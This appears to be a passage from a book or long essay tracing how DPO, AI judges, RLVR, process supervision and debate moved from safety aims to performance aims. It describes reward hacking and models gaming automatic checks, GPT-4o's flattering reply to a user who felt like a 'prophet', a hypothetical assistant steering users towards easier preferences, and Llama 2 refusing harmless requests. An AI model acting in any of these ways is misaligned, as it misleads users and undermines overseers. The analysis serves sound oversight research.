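DPO also makes it easy to train a model without people judging its behaviour as it changes. In the 2017 experiment, people judged the agent's current behaviour as it learned, and the reward model did worse when all the judgments were collected at the start. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, which may contain answers from different models. Lambert writes that pairs work better when they come from the model in training or a closely related one, but his reason is performance. A developer who follows this advice will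 see more of the model's current behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it as oversight.

### Five papers and what they measured

DPO started what Lambert calls an academic movement, with a stream of variants through 2024. Four later papers give an idea of the range.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) analysed the theory of preference learning and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. *SimPO* (Meng et al., 2024) simplified DPO, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) applied preference pairs to mathematics.

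| Method | Main purpose | Main evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Control a model's behaviour without the complexity and instability of RLHF | Writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts, answering in dialogue |
| IPO | Explain what preference methods optimise, and stop DPO from overfitting | Small artificial problems with a few possible actions |
| KTO | Learn from answers marked good or bad, which are easier to collect than pairs | An AI judge's verdicts; tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding |
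| SimPO | Do without the reference model and get better answers | Three chat benchmarks with AI judges |
| Iterative reasoning preference optimization | Improve step-by-step reasoning | School and competition mathematics, science questions |

The DPO paper comes closest to stating a safety motive. Its introduction says that selecting among a model's possible behaviours matters for building safe, effective and controllable systems. Its experiments do not follow up on safety. For dialogue, the team trained on conversations that Anthropic had collected to make an assistant helpful and harmless, then asked GPT-4 which of two responses was more helpful.

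None of the five papers tests a safety claim by looking for worst-case behaviour. The closest is the SimPO paper's supplementary result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Meng and colleagues list as a limitation that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

The methods differ in whether they keep an effective penalty for drifting from the reference model. Azar and colleagues noticed that when the data contain only one judgment on each pair, the preference looks certain, and DPO can then push the rejected answer's probability towards zero however large the penalty weight $\beta$ is. IPO makes the penalty effective again by aiming for a fixed gap between the two answers. The penalty matters for safety, though the argument for IPO is statistical. SimPO removes the reference model, and with it any explicit penalty for drifting.

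The mathematics paper bases preferences on known answers, with no human judge for the model to satisfy or fool. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the software pairs one that reaches the known answer with one that does not. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even while the good solution becomes less likely, provided the bad one's likelihood falls faster. Pang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the model for making the good solution likely in absolute terms. After several rounds, Llama 2's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

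Nothing here shows that these researchers had ever asked the safety question, so they can't be said to have dropped it. Most of them were working on other problems, such as instability, expensive data or arithmetic errors. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to lower the barrier to entry, since people could now experiment with post-training using less computing and simpler code. A method that is easy to try will attract many people who have no interest in its original purpose, and the same would have happened with a better optimizer or a faster chip.

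### AI judges and automatic checks

Human judgements had become the expensive part. Lambert estimates a serious budget for them at $100,000 to $1 million, which most university groups and open projects could not afford. He also describes buying them from data companies, which deliver in weekly batches, and says buyers sometimes have to enforce the contracts with legal threats.

*UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, offered a way around this. Several language models answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers could then pair the highest-scoring answer with a random one from the rest. Zephyr-Beta and its successors learned from such pairs. A year later, Lambert still considered UltraFeedback arguably the best dataset for preference tuning in open projects.

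*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys the methods that followed and gives a second reason for the change. On complex reasoning and coding, human judges often disagree too much to provide a clear signal. AI judges are more consistent, but they tend to favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and text from models of their own family. Researchers correct for these biases by adjusting for length, presenting each pair of answers in both orders, or using a judge from another developer.

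People who worried about RLHF had wanted AI systems to help human judges, so replacing a person with a model does not by itself depart from the safety programme. But in Leike and colleagues' scheme, each assistant helps a person check more than they could alone. A developer who downloads GPT-4's scores gets GPT-4's opinions at an affordable price, without anyone having to look at the answers.

Some preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. Suppose a developer wants a model to follow precise instructions, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, one of Lambert's examples. The developer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it, then labels the first result as chosen and the second as rejected. In the training data, both poems are paired with the prompt that includes the rule. Lambert mentions that the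 poem written without the rule was also the worse one in his example, but it would have been labeled as rejected even if it had been better.

Dropping preferences takes only a small further change. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the model's code. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in late 2024 in their work on the open model Tülu 3. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct attempts, which score 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six wrong ones, which score 0.25 below it, less likely. A problem that the model always or never solves has no effect on training, since every attempt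 scores the same as the average. Many developers therefore select problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time for this stage of training R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in 2025. That is roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for the original training of the underlying model, and Lambert reports that the share has grown quickly since.

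As training runs became longer, many developers also removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model. They had kept it partly to limit over-optimization of a learned reward model, which is less of a problem when a program checks the answer. The change makes engineering sense, although models can game automatic checks too.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids the problem that interested Christiano without solving it. A program checks the model's answer, so the model cannot get a wrong number accepted by making it sound persuasive. But a program can check work only if someone already knew how to specify success, and Christiano was concerned with work whose quality people cannot judge. A business strategy or a proposal for safer AI, for example, has no known correct answer to check it against.

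### A tool for style

Lambert divides post-training into three jobs. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of questions and answers, RLVR improves its performance where answers can be checked, and preference tuning is "largely about *style* of language and subtle human preferences", with a smaller gain in capabilities. He doesn't consider style trivial, and is impatient with people who think post-training in general is "just for vibes". In one of his examples, a person is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking it, while another acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, but most people would prefer the second reply.

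The book's list of early successes of RLHF, which includes summarising and following instructions, ends with "alignment", in quotation marks, referring to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The quotation marks are weak evidence of an attitude towards alignment, and the book uses the word without them elsewhere. Its two accounts of where RLHF came from are more revealing. The introduction says that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify, while a later chapter refers to the notion of alignment that "motivated the invention of RLHF".

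The history chapter supports the first account. It starts with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions one at a time, and presents the 2017 experiment as a continuation of that work. It first describes reward models as a way to study alignment when it reaches the 2018 work of Leike and colleagues. Christiano recalls that the safety motive came first, in about 2015. The two accounts can both be accurate, since the chapter traces the technique while Christiano recalls his own work, but a student who learns the subject from this chapter will see safety as a later concern.

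Lambert writes in his chapter on the nature of preferences that people currently study RLHF to maximise performance on specific skills, not to measure how well a model matches particular values. He also gives many reasons to doubt that a single score can capture what people want. Preferences change over time and depend on how the choice is presented, and impossibility theorems limit how the preferences of many people can be combined. These are serious objections to RLHF as a theory of human values, but they matter much less to someone who wants a model that customers enjoy using.

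The same tools now shape a model's personality (see the chapter on products). Anthropic introduced "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024, as part of what it called alignment fine-tuning, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who leads that work, has explained that the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait, without any human preference data.

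Lambert illustrates the result by asking several versions of a small Llama model, each trained to have a different personality, where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one mocks the user's ambition to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but every version declines to help. The refusal is the part that matters for safety, and it was already there before the personality training, which changed only its manner. He concludes that for industry, RLHF is more likely a performance tool for capturing users' interest than a safety tool, and warns that the same methods can instil bad traits as easily as good ones.

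Part of this shift was a reaction to clumsy safety training. In 2023 Llama 2's chat model became known for refusing harmless requests. One widely used test was to ask how to "kill" (stop) a process on a Linux computer, and chatbots of the time answered that harming living beings was wrong. Lambert attributes such failures more to the choice of training data and the instructions companies gave deployed models than to RLHF itself. He writes that as developers learned to avoid these failures, the idea that post-training is primarily about safety faded.

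### What "alignment" came to mean

As the method spread, people used the word "alignment" more loosely. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term that can unite people because nobody has fixed what it refers to. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be aligned with human values. A footnote in the paper lists what researchers had proposed aligning it with, including standards, wants, motives, intents, goals and norms of communication, with the prevention of catastrophe last.

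Someone building a dataset can't leave the goal vague, and Kirk and colleagues separate two decisions the builder has to make. One is whether to ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or to name specific qualities, such as honesty. The other is whether to prescribe a definition or let the judges apply their own. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, asked which summary was best but prescribed in detail what "best" meant. Ziegler and colleagues described the evaluation of summaries as subjective but, on the same page, treated disagreement as noise to be averaged out. Teams that decide differently can both say that they have aligned a model, even if one has enforced a company's rules and the other has recorded the tastes of the judges who happened to take part.

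By the time "alignment" reached textbooks, it had become the name of a stage in building a model. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Xiao and Zhu (2026) note that in language processing the word used to mean matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. It now means fitting a model's outputs to human expectations, and the book divides the making of a model into a pre-training stage and an alignment stage. The second stage includes teaching a model to follow instructions and writing a good prompt. Their first example of misalignment is a model that does not do what the user asked because nobody has trained it to. They also discuss harmful content, and they call AI safety "a concept closely related to alignment". In earlier AI safety usage the relation was closer, because alignment was a proposed solution to a safety problem.

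Song's survey goes further in the same direction. It treats "alignment tuning", a phase of post-training, as a problem of designing a data pipeline: how to generate candidate answers, judge them, and turn the judgements into a training signal. Song says that a model's safety is mainly shaped in this phase, so safety remains a concern, but as one of several qualities that a good pipeline delivers, along with helpfulness and honesty. For fundamental limitations such as reward hacking, the survey refers readers to Casper and colleagues.

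Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how vague alignment papers are about values. They started with four much-cited papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and read the remaining 94. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. Only 29 of the 94 reported how many people had supplied the preference judgements, and the number was usually below 100.

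The figures are less reliable than they look. Two of the five readers coded each paper, and Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences, 75.1% on whether it defines values at all, and 51% on whether it treats values as fixed or changing. After correcting for chance, agreement on whether a paper defines values was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leans towards RLHF, because every paper in it cites at least one of four papers about training language models or agents on human feedback, and it ends just as the use of RLVR was starting to grow quickly.

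A bigger difficulty is that researchers can leave values undefined and still care about safety. In a 2023 study in the sample, OpenAI researchers explicitly state that hard philosophical questions about human values need not be solved before a superhuman model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe. Leike and colleagues, whose plan for supervising superhuman systems is also in the sample, described their approach as compatible with any ethical outlook. Both papers are among the most safety-focused in the sample, and both teams left values open on purpose. Smart and colleagues object to that choice because they want to know whose values a system will serve. Ethics researchers make this objection to alignment as a whole, and it applies to the originators of RLHF as much as to those who adopted it.

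The loose vocabulary has practical effects. Smart and colleagues describe how the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives, relying on the company's claim that its training method aligned them with human values. They report that nobody had independently evaluated that claim. A buyer may take "aligned" as an assurance about harm when the developer means that the model has been through a certain stage of training.

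A fair reply is that making a model do what its users want is a legitimate aim of alignment and, in the plainest sense, the original one. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in this respect, whatever the motive, and a model that cannot follow simple instructions is unlikely to follow important ones. On this view, DPO and related methods made alignment economical enough for everyone to use, which is roughly what Leike and colleagues had hoped for.

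The reply is a good defence of the word but does less to address the safety question, because a higher score on a chat benchmark is almost no evidence about a model's performance on work that people cannot judge. Even in ordinary conversation, users can approve of responses that do not serve them well. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the chatbot so agreeable that when a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert attributes such behaviour to preference data that give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. He expects the alignment goals of RLHF to regain importance as models become more embedded in people's lives and such failures do more damage.

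## Supervising reasoning steps: from human judgement to automatic scoring

RLHF and DPO usually reward finished answers, so a model can score well by making a bad answer look good. One proposed remedy is process supervision, in which people judge each step of a model's reasoning and training rewards the steps they approve. Outcome supervision rewards the result however the model reached it. Of the methods that safety researchers promoted, process supervision gives the clearest test of whether a design feature that mattered for safety survived adoption, because the researchers who changed the feature wrote the change as a formula.

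### Why people should approve the steps

The research organisation Ought made the safety case in *The spectrum* (2022). Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "avoid side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes that do not fully separate what is good from what merely seems good. If a very capable system could raise its score more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, Ought expected it to do so eventually.

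One of its examples is a system that advises a business. A developer can train it on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, approves in advance. With the second method, a profitable manoeuvre earns no reward if the supervisor would never approve it. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood the parts and the plan, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

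The argument holds only if a person understands a step well enough to endorse it and judges it on its merits, without waiting to see whether it leads to a good result.

Ought also favoured supervising reasoning steps because it was useful. Nobody can train a system on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts, but people can judge the reasoning behind such a forecast today. It still expected strong pressure to train on results instead, since a developer can "almost always do better" on any single measure by training the whole system that way. Like RLHF, the idea came from Paul Christiano. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote in favour of the idea, said Christiano was his main source for it.

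### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and counted wrong final answers separately from mistakes in the reasoning behind right answers. The reasoning mistakes interested them more from a safety perspective because a program that checks answers will not catch them.

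The team trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate full solutions written by people. They gave another version only five worked examples, had it attempt the training problems, and trained it on the attempts that reached the right number. At test time, each version made 96 attempts at a problem, and the team either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

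| How the model learned | How the team chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
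| From human solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Comparing only final answers would show little difference between the first two rows. The reasoning error rates are noisy, since they come from 200 problems per model and depend on how raters' judgements are counted. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both human raters had to see a mistake, and 31.7% if only one did.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

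To produce the step labels, people compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The labels mattered less than one might expect. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

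They warned against relying on this outside mathematics. Faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number, but in other domains bad behaviour can improve the outcome being rewarded. Their example is an assistant that learns to maximise its users' total satisfaction by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people evaluate each action separately, a later change in the users' preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage the steering. The team acknowledged that grade-school arithmetic cannot test this. They also cautioned that the reasoning a model writes down may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

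### The safer method also scored higher

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI released in May 2023, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder mathematics problems, from the MATH dataset. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To make the most of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer.

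The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single bad step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 each give about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.09.

For each of 500 test problems, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions. The reward model trained on steps picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again did better, as it did on recent examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition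 mathematics, where it scored 72.9% against 63.8% for training on final answers.

Safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the performance a developer gives up to use a safer method. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI reported that process supervision had a negative tax, "at least in the math domain", and hoped this would encourage adoption. Jan Leike, one of the authors, had wanted alignment methods to be economical.

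The safety half of the claim had less evidence behind it. The announcement credits process supervision with training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", but the experiment trained only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions. The team also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Uesato and colleagues had counted faulty reasoning separately, which was the measurement closest to the safety question. The study that made process supervision famous kept the human judges but showed their value by a higher score, which made it easy to read as a result about capabilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among ways to improve a model after its main training, with a gain of about 8%.

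### A new definition of a good step

Few groups could pay people to label 800,000 steps of difficult mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do without human labellers. The team came from DeepSeek and from universities in China, Hong Kong and the United States. They drew on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

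To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. If there are $N$ continuations, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

Suppose the model continues from a step eight times and gets the right answer six times. The step scores $6/8 = 0.75$. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that gives a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so this step would score 1. They used the cruder rule to train their reward models because it was convenient.

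The rule might well give a perfect score to a sentence claiming that there are two days in a day. The sentence goes on to multiply six by two, so a model that continues from there only has to report the number 12, and all eight continuations might succeed. A sensible first move in a very hard problem may lead to the right answer only once in eight tries, for a score of 0.125. A lucky guess also scores well, as does a mistake that the continuing model corrects or ignores.

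The cruder rule is especially likely to pass a bad step, because one correct continuation is enough. If each continuation from a bad step independently has a probability $p$ of ending correctly, the step passes with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.2$, that is 59% with four continuations and 83% with eight. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, the cruder rule agreed with them 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, which they attributed to false positives.

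Scoring steps automatically in this way meets neither condition of Ought's argument, because nobody has to understand the step and its score depends entirely on what follows from it. Uesato and colleagues had described their reward model trained on final answers in almost the same terms, as estimating at each step the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, and had called this outcome supervision. They had also pointed out that someone who evaluates intermediate steps may really be deferring to the results.

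In mathematics, the damage is a badly explained answer. But if a developer scored the satisfaction-seeking assistant this way, steering a user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy would score well because it works. The training would then encourage the behaviour that process supervision was meant to discourage.

As with DPO, nothing suggests that the team ever asked the safety question. They wanted step scores because these locate errors precisely and help in reinforcement learning. They succeeded by that standard. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

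### What cheap labels bought, and what they missed

Automatic labels can be defended because they made the method affordable, and a safety method that only the richest laboratories can afford will not protect many people. Wang and colleagues produced about four times as much data as OpenAI had released, and on MATH their reward model did better than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. They attributed this partly to the amount of data and partly to the fact that OpenAI's labellers had worked on solutions by GPT-4, which did not resemble those of the open models in the test. The automatic labels' 86% agreement with human ones is respectable, though Wang and colleagues acknowledged the noise and left a full comparison to later work.

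Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, made that comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd labels and another on OpenAI's human labels. When each reward model picked the best of eight solutions, the average score was 64.3% with the Math-Shepherd labels and 64.9% with the human labels. Taking the most common answer gave 66.2%.

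They then tested whether the reward models could find the faulty step in solutions that still reach the right answer. The model trained on human labels found it in 38.2% of cases, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels in 3.8%. These averages give seven grade-school problems as much weight as 259 olympiad-level ones. Counting every case equally gives roughly 33% and 4%, so the gap remains, although even the model trained on human labels missed about two-thirds of the faults.

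The defence holds up best on easy problems. The Qwen team also automatically labelled the steps of 860,000 of its own solutions, trained a model on them, and scored it from 0 to 100 on finding the first error in faulty solutions and accepting sound ones. On grade-school problems, this model scored 74.0 and the model trained on human labels scored 68.2. On olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8 and the human-label model scored 44.3, even though the human labels were fewer and came only from the MATH dataset. Automatic labels therefore work best where a person could most easily have checked the reasoning, but safety researchers wanted process supervision mainly for the hard cases.

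Zhang and colleagues also found that several published step-level reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These models had partly reverted to judging outcomes. The team attributed this to testing the models only on whether they pick right answers, and recommended also testing whether they can find faulty steps.

To address this, the team asked a large language model to judge each step directly and kept only the examples where it agreed with the automatic method on the location of the error. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples found 53.9% of the hidden faults. The team wrote about reliability and trustworthiness and made no argument about dangerous AI, but its method recovered half of the lost feature, since each step was again judged directly, though by a model instead of a person.

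### DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning that people would not have chosen

Thirteen months after Math-Shepherd, DeepSeek gave up learned step scores for its main reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing time and complicates the process. DeepSeek still thought such models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. For training on mathematics and code, it rewarded right answers and a fixed format, a case of RLVR.

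These are practical objections, and the third is also a concern in the safety literature. DeepSeek goes further in the introduction, suspecting that human patterns of reasoning would hold a model back and hoping that free exploration would turn up "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Ought wanted to reward only steps that a person would approve of, a restriction that DeepSeek saw as a drawback.

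Training this way raised the accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known American mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a small reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance in return, a small alignment tax. For general requests, a separate safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, but the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek thus still checked some aspects of the reasoning's content and readability, but stopped checking whether each step was sound. Whether people can read and trust a model's reasoning has since become a safety concern in its own right.

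Later teaching material presents the choice as good engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that R1 learned to correct itself, which would not have happened if rewards for each step had "micromanaged" the reasoning. It adds that rewarding results alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

### Step scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to use step-level reward models after R1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers their use in mathematics, code, robotics and agents. *PRO-Step* (2026) has since applied them to systems that look up documents, and *BioPRM* (2026) has applied them to laboratory instructions in biology.

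Recent works rarely describe the method's purpose as Ought did. *VeriGate* (2026) presents it as a remedy for sparse rewards, which slow learning because the model gets feedback only on its final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a way to make training signals less noisy, and warns that a model may learn to produce steps that merely sound correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge, and repeats the rule of counting successful continuations. None of the three gives human endorsement of the reasoning as a purpose, and they mention people, if at all, as an expensive source of labels. Three works are too few to represent the whole literature, but they include a survey and a textbook, from which newcomers learn what a method is for.

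The change matters more as the method moves from mathematics to agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's individual action is often unclear, so researchers estimate it from the eventual outcome. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of supervision to diverge in this setting.

Some researchers still judge the step itself. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) call a step good only if it is accurate, fits what came before and can be verified with common knowledge or a simple calculation. A step that takes great effort to check counts as bad, but a reasonable step can still count as good if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. Most of these criteria resemble Ought's, although the data are synthetic. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a checker for medical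 notes that draws on clinicians' expertise and aims to select the notes physicians prefer. Their approval matters here because doctors have to use the notes. The checker gave a score of 0.0067 to a line that invented a treatment for a strained neck.

Safety researchers have also kept the original idea, which some have called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") since January 2025. The system learns to do well only in the short term, and any foresight has to come from an overseer who approves its actions in advance.

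## Debate and weak-to-strong training as ways to raise accuracy

Safety researchers proposed debate and weak-to-strong generalization as ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a supervisor that is often wrong but ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers now also use both names for methods meant mainly to raise test scores.

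### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument on which the debaters think the decision depends, not a full comparison of the two places. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because she would have conceded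 that Bali is better than Alaska.

In principle, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. If Alice claims there are 170, she has to say how many lie in each half of the range, such as 95 below 500 and 75 above. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. After about ten splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one agent's answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP, which mathematicians believe is a smaller class. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since human judges are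 not algorithms and trained debaters are not perfect.

Language models could not yet hold such a debate, so the team used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Both players saw the whole picture, which stood in for greater intelligence. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the pictures. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. The players were search programs assigned to be honest or dishonest, so the experiment tested whether honesty is the better strategy but not whether training would produce it.

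OpenAI's post announcing the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018) described the aim as training AI on tasks far beyond human ability "while remaining in line with human preferences". People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues were unsure whether human judges were good enough for honest arguments to win.

### Copies of one model that compare answers

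Five years later, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used "debate" to mean something different in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In their method, several copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the other answers and writes a new one, and this can repeat for several rounds.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model counted 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the second copy's work, the first changed its answer to 560, then to the correct answer, 595, a round later.

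| Feature | Irving and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | One debater wins and the other loses | A prompt tells every copy to update its answer using the others |
| Who decides | A judge weaker than the debaters | The copies themselves, usually by converging |
| When the debate takes place | During training, to make honesty pay | After training, whenever someone asks a question |
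| What the experiments measure | How often the judge sides with the honest player | How often the final answer is right |

Du and colleagues called the 2018 proposal the work most similar to theirs, but noted that it relied on humans to assess the debate and determine safety. Their own inspiration was *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's 1986 book. Their stated purpose was better reasoning and fewer invented facts, so they had no safety motivation to lose.

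By their own measure, the method worked. With three copies and two rounds, they reported these scores:

| Task | One copy | Majority vote of three copies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.9% | not tested | 71.1% |
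| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | not tested | 45.2% |

Debate's lead over voting in school mathematics is within the margin of error, since the test had only 100 problems. The comparison also favours debate, because the vote used three answers while the copies of the model in a debate wrote at least six.

Du and colleagues found the copies "agreeable", and got better results from prompts that made them more stubborn. The copies almost always reached a consensus, and they confidently confirmed it even when it was wrong. That is when a human overseer would most need an objection, and in the 2018 game an agent could win by raising one.

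Later writers have blended the two ideas. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on recommending things users would not expect to like, cites the 2018 proposal, without mentioning its human judge, in a list of techniques that improve reasoning and factuality by letting models communicate.

### Debate against a simple vote

When the goal is accuracy, the obvious alternative to debate is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. For a Llama model, one copy averaged 62.0%, the best form of debate 69.9% and voting 72.4%. For a Qwen model, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. Voting also took less compute, because it used only the answers that the copies had written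 before debating. However, voting's lead with Qwen depends on one task, arithmetic, where it scored 99% against 76% for the form of debate with the best average. On the other six tasks, both methods averaged about 73%.

Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. An agent's belief is like a tally with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads an identical agent's answer and adds a mark for that answer.

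- There is a 60% chance that the other agent is right. The tally becomes four to two, and the reader is now right 66.7% of the time.
- There is a 40% chance that the other agent is wrong. The tally becomes three to three, and the reader is right 50% of the time.

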